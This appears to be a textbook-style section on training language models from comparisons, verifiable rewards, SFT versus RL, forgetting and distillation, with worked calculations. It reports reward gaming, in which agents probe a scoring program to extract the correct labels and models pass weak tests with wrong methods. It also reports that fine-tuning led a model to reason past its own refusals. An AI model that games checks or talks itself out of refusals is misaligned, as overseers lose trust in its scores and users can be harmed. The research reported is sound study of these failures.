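In robotics, *RoboReward* (2026) reports a strong positive correlation between reward accuracy and results in simulated tasks. This may still be compatible with the earlier finding, because *RoboReward* measures accuracy as the average error in the predicted reward, which depends on the size of the gaps between rewards as well as their order.

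Some mistakes in a reward may be useful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that errors on answers the model almost never writes have little effect at first, and that underrating a mediocre answer can speed up learning. Suppose a model writes a mediocre answer worth 0.5 with a probability of 30%, an excellent one worth 1 with a probability of 1%, and worthless ones otherwise. The average reward is 0.16. Training pushes each answer up or down by its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. The push is 0.3 × 0.34 = 0.102 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.008 for the excellent one, so training mostly favours the mediocre answer and can get stuck on it for a long time. If the mediocre answer wrongly gets a reward of zero, training pushes up only the excellent one. Measures of accuracy that took such effects into account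 usually predicted results better than ordinary accuracy, but sometimes still predicted them poorly.

### Turning comparisons back into a supervised loss

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning is complicated. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to skip both steps and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

The derivation starts from the formula for the best trade-off between reward and drift:

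best probability = starting probability × e^(r/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r = β × ln(best probability / starting probability) + β × ln Z.

Nobody can compute Z, because that would mean adding up over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains only the language model's own probabilities. Let u be the logarithm of the current probability divided by the starting probability, for the preferred answer, and v the same for the rejected one. Then

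loss = −ln [1/(1 + e^(−β(u − v)))].

Before training, u and v are both zero, so the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, β(u − v) rises to 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63. For the predicted preference to reach 73%, β(u − v) must be 1, which requires the odds between the two answers to change by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. If each answer has 200 tokens, this takes an average change of only about 2.5% in the probability of each token.

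This method is again supervised learning, with a fixed dataset and a cross-entropy loss, and the model generates no text during training. Training gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. In the paper's experiments, training without this weighting could ruin the model. The method did at least as well as reinforcement learning with a reward model on summaries, dialogue and controlling the tone of film reviews, for models with up to 6 billion parameters. Malik and colleagues later got slightly better results from reinforcement learning than from a comparable model trained with this method, but only with their best reward model.

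Over-optimisation can still occur without a reward model. The loss depends only on the difference between u and v, so it also falls when both answers become less probable, provided the rejected answer's probability falls further. The model can then give more probability to answers that nobody has compared. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described direct methods, with GPT-4 judging the answers. Correcting for a bias towards long answers did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Wrong labels also affect the language model directly, because there is no reward model between them.

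### Rewards from answer keys and tests

For some tasks a program can check the answer, so no person or reward model needs to judge it. Rewards from such checks are called verifiable rewards. In mathematics the label is the final answer, and in programming it is a set of tests. The label may be a single number even when a demonstration might take a mathematician an hour to write out. The model can reach the answer by any method, including ones no demonstrator would have thought of.

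Checking only the final result leaves the rest of the answer unsupervised. Asked to simplify 16/64, a model could cross out the two sixes and get 1/4, which is correct. The program gives it a reward of 1, and training makes the trick more probable. On 12/24, crossing out the twos gives 1/4 again, but the right answer is 1/2. A large and varied set of problems would expose this trick, but might not expose a subtler one. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) recommends a process reward model, which scores each step, when the quality of the reasoning matters. But this reintroduces a learned scorer, which makes errors of its own.

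Tests leave similar gaps. Suppose a program should return the larger of two numbers, and the two tests use the inputs 1 and 2, and 3 and 5. A program that always returns the second number passes both. Shang and colleagues point out that tests can never cover everything a program should do, and that checkers for mathematics also misread some answers.

A capable system may also exploit the check itself. In the 2026 experiment by Wen and colleagues on learning from a weak model's labels, some AI agents worked out the correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching their score. The agents were aiming for a high score, but it was not used as a reward to train them. If it had been, training would have made this behaviour more likely, because the scoring program treated labels found this way the same as genuine predictions.

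Developers sometimes give partial credit, such as a share of the reward for passing some of the tests, so that a model gets some signal on hard problems. Shang and colleagues found that this can backfire if the model starts out much more likely to write partly correct answers than fully correct ones. The model then learns to keep writing partly correct answers, as with the mediocre answer worth 0.5.

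## Imitating good answers compared with being rewarded for them

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) both change a language model by making particular answers more or less probable. They differ in which answers they use and how much they change the probability of each one.

### The two gradients

Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives to an answer y, and let ∇ ln π(y) be the direction in which to move the parameters to make that answer more probable. If the demonstration is y*, SFT moves the parameters along

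∇ ln π(y*).

RL has the model write its own answers and moves along the average, over those answers, of

A(y) × ∇ ln π(y).

A(y) is the advantage, which measures how an answer's reward compares with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. GRPO, a widely used RL method for language models, computes it by subtracting the average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58.

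Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, single out two differences between these formulas. RL trains on the model's own answers, while SFT trains on someone else's. RL also directly lowers the probability of bad answers, while SFT only raises the probability of the demonstration, and other answers become less likely because the probabilities must add up to 1.

SFT can help on hard problems where RL can't. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and RL gives no training signal for that problem, but a demonstration still shows the model a solution.

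### The reward hidden in imitation

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, showed that the SFT gradient is also an RL gradient with an unusual reward. Give a reward of 1 to an answer that matches the demonstration exactly and 0 to any other, then divide the reward by the model's probability of writing that answer. The average over the model's own answers is

Σ π(y) × [reward(y) / π(y)] × ∇ ln π(y).

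Every term is zero except the one for the demonstration. In that term π(y*) cancels, which leaves ∇ ln π(y*), the SFT gradient.

The weight 1/π(y*) is 2 if the model gives the demonstration a probability of 0.5, and 100 if the probability is 0.01. At 0.01, a model rewarded for exact matches would succeed about once in 100 attempts, and SFT is equivalent to counting that success 100 times. Wu and colleagues argue that this weighting makes the model overfit to answers it would rarely have written.

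Their correction, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies the loss by the same probability, which cancels the weight. They apply it to each token separately because the probability of a whole demonstration is far too small to be useful. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole sequence has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. The change takes one line of code. The table shows how strongly each method pushes up the score of a demonstrated token.

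| Probability of the token | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

DFT barely corrects the model when it gives a token in the demonstration a very low probability. Squared error has the same property, which was a defect in the hospital's pneumonia software because a low probability for the label meant that the model was wrong. In a demonstration, a low probability may only mean that the model would have worded the answer differently.

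The weight of 100 appears only in the rewritten formula, and the push in ordinary SFT never exceeds 1. So although the derivation is correct, it doesn't show that SFT generalises badly, which has to be tested experimentally.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 100,000 mathematics solutions and averaged each model's accuracy over five tests. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 21.3% to 23.6% with SFT and to 37.2% with DFT. Llama 3.1 (8B) rose from 1.0% to 6.3% with SFT and to 11.0% with DFT. On a programming test, SFT lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score from 62.2% to 54.9%, while DFT raised it to 67.7%. A smaller mathematics model trained with DFT on its own correct answers averaged 35.4%, compared with 32.0% for GRPO.

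On factual questions, SFT did better instead, raising accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. A model that has never seen someone's birthday gives the right date a probability of about 1/365, so DFT shrinks the correction to about 1/365 of its normal size. DFT works best when the model already has most of the ability it needs.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Imitation* that SFT on tokens is a special case of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. In their account, the trained model contains a reward for every token, whereas Wu and colleagues interpret SFT as using a single reward for an exact match.

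To recover the token rewards, they compare the finished model with a copy saved halfway through SFT. If a token's probability rose from 0.2 to 0.4, its reward is ln 2, or 0.69. If it fell from 0.2 to 0.1, the reward is −0.69. Using the finished model's log probabilities alone would favour short answers, because log probabilities are never positive and each extra token can only lower the total.

In one example, the researchers changed the multiplier in a correct overtime pay calculation from 1.2 to 2.2, and the wrong digit got a low reward. They then trained the SFT models further with RL on these rewards, using the same prompts, and the models' scores on instruction-following tests improved.

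The two accounts are compatible because many rewards can explain the same behaviour. Li and colleagues' version has the practical advantage that it can score answers nobody demonstrated.

### Forgetting

Training a model on a new task can damage abilities it already had. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how much of this damage SFT and RL cause. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. Stronger models wrote the mathematics and science answers used for SFT. The RL versions received a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for drifting from the original model.

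Researchers trained dozens of versions with different settings, using either reinforcement learning (RL) or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and compared those that did equally well on the new task. The RL versions kept nearly all their performance on unrelated tests, while the SFT versions lost a good deal, especially after training on mathematics. Larger models had the same problem. At 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, models trained with SFT could reach high accuracy on the science questions only by losing old abilities.

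The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's outputs on the new task had moved from the original model's. The researchers measured this with the KL divergence, which for two sets of probabilities P and Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) × ln(P(y)/Q(y)).

The KL divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. The order matters because KL(P‖Q) averages over outputs drawn from P, while KL(Q‖P) averages over outputs drawn from Q.

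To study the effect with little compute, the researchers built a small task called ParityMNIST. A network sees a handwritten digit and has to name any digit of the same parity, so for a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. The network first learned this task roughly, together with recognising clothing. The researchers then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

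The RL version was free to settle on any mixture of right answers. One SFT version learned from labels that called every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, which is correct but arbitrary. With invented probabilities for a picture of a 4, the difference might look like this:

| Model | "0" | Each of 2, 4, 6, 8 | Each odd digit | KL(original‖trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 | – |
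| Trained on rewards | 0.198 | 0.198 | 0.002 | 0.43 |
| Trained on the label 0 | 0.986 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 3.56 |

Both trained models are right 99% of the time, but training also unnecessarily removed the second model's tendency to use the other even digits.

Forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against the KL divergence, regardless of the training method. The curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (an R² of 0.96), while changes in the network's weights accounted for at most 58%. For the language models, the fit was weaker, with an R² of 0.71.

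If distance is what matters, SFT should do well with labels that keep the model close to where it started. The researchers tested this by taking the original network's probabilities, removing the digits of the wrong parity, rescaling the rest, and drawing each label from the result. In the example, each even digit would be the label a fifth of the time. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL did. SFT on the outputs of a network trained with RL caused roughly as much forgetting as RL.

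The researchers also tested which of the two differences between the gradients protected the model's old abilities. On the science questions, they added a method that trains only on the model's own correct answers and one that trains on other models' answers, both good and bad. The first behaved like RL and the second like SFT. The model therefore kept its old abilities because it trained on its own outputs, and making bad answers less likely had little effect. This contradicts an explanation that Lai and colleagues proposed in the same year.

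Shenfeld and colleagues give a theoretical reason why RL stays close to the original model. Suppose the original model's right answers have a total probability of 0.8. Discarding the wrong answers and dividing the remaining probabilities by 0.8 gives a model that is always right, with a KL(trained‖original) of ln(1/0.8), or 0.22. No other model that is always right has a lower KL(trained‖original). The paper proves that RL with rewards of 0 and 1 reaches this closest solution under idealised conditions, which neural networks do not generally meet. The proof uses KL(trained‖original), whereas KL(original‖trained) predicted forgetting best, though on ParityMNIST the two predicted it almost equally well (0.93 and 0.96).

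How much a model forgets during SFT should depend on who wrote the demonstrations. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that demonstrations from a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model, whose outputs were presumably more like the large model's. The paper's theory is that RL strengthens every strategy that works on the training problems, while SFT strengthens only the ones in the demonstrations. Even so, the paper's SFT-trained Qwen model beat the RL models on a test of graduate-level science.

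### Whether imitation generalises

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known answer to whether a model can apply a new skill in unfamiliar situations, which is a separate question from whether it keeps its old abilities. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning (RL) helps a model do this, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) tends to make it memorize its training examples.

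The researchers used two tasks. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. The training prompts gave jacks, queens and kings a value of 10 each, and the test prompts gave them values of 11, 12 and 13. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and "east", and then had to use "left" and "right" in the test. Each task had a text version and an image version.

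The researchers first trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model with SFT, then continued with either RL or more SFT, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows accuracy under the new rules.

| Task | Before | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
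| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

(The navigation figures count individual steps, not whole routes.)

SFT clearly did harm here, but RL's gains in the card game were small and depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from a checking program. In the text version, the gain was 6 points with ten rounds of checking and only 0.5 with one.

Without SFT, the Llama model gave long, rambling replies from which the program could not extract an answer, and every RL run failed. RL also could not fix a model that had already had too much SFT.

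The training prompts never varied the rule, so the demonstrations fitted both "follow the rule in the prompt" and "a king is always 10". The same ambiguity lets an image classifier rely on a scanner's mark. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) traced much of SFT's failure to such fixed prompts. Varying the instructions during training let models follow new ones, and adding written reasoning to the demonstrations helped with harder problems. With both changes, SFT matched or beat RL on the paper's tests.

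In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model, on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long solutions written by a larger model. The solutions included the larger model's false starts and checks, and the researchers kept only solutions with the right final answer. To measure transfer between subjects, they then tested the fine-tuned model on programming, science and other subjects missing from the training data.

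The model's score on a programming test fell from 37.5% to 14.8% after 20 training steps, then rose to 55.1% after 640 steps, or eight passes through the data. A developer who stopped after one pass would have missed most of this gain. The model's answers on that test grew from about 800 tokens to 22,000 at step 40, then shrank to 12,500. Early in training, the model copied the length of the demonstrations and kept following unproductive paths. Later it made better use of checking its work and changing course.

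The content of the demonstrations mattered as much as the length of training. The table shows results for the same model trained on different data.

| Training data | Programming | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 14.7% |
| Long solutions with verified answers | 55.1% | 66.0% |
| The same solutions without the exploratory reasoning | 40.3% | 17.0% |
| Short human-written solutions of mixed quality | 20.4% | 14.0% |
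| Long solutions to a simple arithmetic game | 43.8% | 41.7% |

The last row shows that the model can learn a way of working from demonstrations. The game requires hardly any mathematical knowledge, but its solutions contain a lot of trial, error and checking. The human-written solutions made the model worse at programming. Ren and colleagues note that earlier studies of SFT, including the one that introduced DFT, often used data of this kind. Some of DFT's advantage may therefore come from ignoring parts of poor demonstrations.

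Smaller models gained less. A model with 1.7 billion parameters hardly improved on any test, and on one problem it repeated "Let me check" dozens of times until it reached its length limit.

The training also weakened the model's refusals. It fully answered 53.7% of harmful requests, up from 20.0% before the training, while the version trained without the exploratory reasoning fully answered 23.3%. The model's reasoning often justified answering, for example by calling a request educational. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to work around obstacles and treated its own refusal as another obstacle. None of the demonstrations concerned harmful requests, so this is another case of training that changes behaviour on subjects it didn't cover.

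Other studies still find that RL transfers better. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained models with each method from the same starting point on the same data. For Qwen2.5-7B, SFT cut the score on a common-sense test from 77.6% to 30.1%, while RL lowered it only to 76.1%. SFT quickly added many specialised features to the models, while RL made smaller changes that continued throughout training. They also found a few features that were more active when the RL model solved problems the original model had failed. Disabling these features made the RL model worse at several kinds of task, and strengthening them improved the original model.

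Hou, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (November 2026) that such comparisons give SFT too little data. Typically, both methods use the same problems, but SFT gets one solution to each while RL learns from eight attempts. Hou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve sets of other tasks. RL raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one solution per problem did as well as RL on mathematics but worse on the other tasks.

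They then gave SFT as many correct solutions as RL had produced, about 39,000, which nearly closed the gap. Adding 98,000 attempts with wrong final answers, to match RL's total number of attempts, closed it completely. This is surprising because SFT also trains the model to produce those wrong attempts. The researchers suggest that the attempts still contained useful intermediate steps. Larger datasets also included more of the rarer solution methods, which the trained models used to answer more questions.

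The best dataset took 90% of its solutions from a model already trained with RL and 10% from a stronger model, and SFT on this mixture generalised better than RL. This method doesn't replace RL, because most of its data comes from a model trained with RL. But the result supports Shenfeld and colleagues' conclusion that the difference between SFT and RL comes mostly from the answers a model trains on rather than from the loss.

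Answer format may also explain part of the gap. After SFT on the stronger model's solutions alone, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test where guessing gets roughly 10%. A score that far below chance suggests that the model often failed to give its answer in the expected form, rather than that it had lost the knowledge.

The two studies therefore measured different things under different conditions. Chu and colleagues trained on one fixed rule without long reasoning, then tested on a changed rule. Ren and colleagues trained a strong base model for a long time on varied problems with checked solutions, then tested on a different subject. RL meets some of Ren and colleagues' conditions automatically, because the model writes many different attempts in its own style and a program checks them, whereas with SFT someone has to build them into the dataset.

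SFT can even outperform reinforcement learning under such conditions. Ren and colleagues also trained their model with GRPO on the same problems for the same number of steps, and it reached 44.0% on programming and 19.7% on competition mathematics, well below SFT. The comparison did not equalise the amount of computation, and the SFT model learned from a larger model's solutions. Such solutions can demonstrate methods a model has never tried, whereas a reward only scores the model's own attempts.

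### Mixing the two signals

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed work from 2023 to 2025 and found a rapid shift towards training that combines demonstrations with rewards. One method gives the model the beginning of a good solution and has it write the rest, applying the SFT loss to the beginning and an RL reward to the rest. Another switches to demonstrations when the model's success rate falls below a threshold. A third uses SFT only for the hardest questions, where RL provides little training signal. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) keeps the SFT loss unchanged but rewrites the demonstrations to be more like the model's own outputs.

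On-policy distillation combines the two more closely. A student model writes an answer, and a teacher model scores every token in it. The reward for a token is

ln(teacher's probability / student's probability).

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.1, the reward is ln(0.1/0.5), or −1.61. If the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher 0.6, the reward is ln(0.6/0.2), or 1.10. The student trains on its own outputs, as in RL, and *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) notes that this limits compounding errors. The student also gets information about every token, as in SFT, whereas an ordinary reward gives one number for the whole answer.

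This reward makes the student minimise KL(student‖teacher), as *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) proves. The divergence is the sum, over all tokens, of the student's probability times ln(student/teacher). By the product rule, its gradient has two parts. The first is minus the RL gradient for this reward, so following the RL gradient lowers the divergence. The second is the gradient of the sum of the student's probabilities, which is zero because they always add up to 1. In practice, according to *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026), most developers score only the token the student wrote, because comparing the whole vocabulary at every step takes too much computation.

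SFT on a teacher's answers minimises the divergence in the other order, KL(teacher‖student), and the order affects what the student learns. Suppose a teacher uses two good phrasings equally often and a student always uses the first. KL(student‖teacher) is only ln 2, or about 0.69, but KL(teacher‖student) is infinite because the student never uses the second phrasing. SFT therefore pushes the student to learn all the ways the teacher answers, while on-policy distillation lets it keep to one good way.

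On-policy distillation gives a weak training signal when the student rarely does the right thing. Suppose the teacher gives two possible tokens a probability of 0.5 each, but the student gives the first only 0.001. Under the formulas in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), SFT on the teacher's outputs raises the first token's score by 0.499 on average, while on-policy distillation raises it by 0.007. DFT has the same weakness with unfamiliar facts, and RL has it with problems the model never solves. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) names vanishing learning signals as a cause of failure.

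There is some evidence that on-policy distillation also reduces forgetting. In a small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), SFT and on-policy distillation moved a model almost exactly the same distance from its starting point, but the model kept 83% of its earlier performance after SFT and 95% after distillation. This suggests that distance does not fully explain forgetting. The paper did not use KL divergence to measure distance, so its result doesn't directly contradict the curve from ParityMNIST.

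By 2026, developers were using these signals at different stages of the same training. Demonstrations come first because they can teach a format, a fact or a skill that the model would almost never produce on its own. Rewards come next, for tasks where a program or a reward model can evaluate the model's attempts. Scores from several specialised teachers can then be used to combine the teachers' skills in one model. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) sets out the general form of this method, which IQuest Research used for IQuest-Q1.
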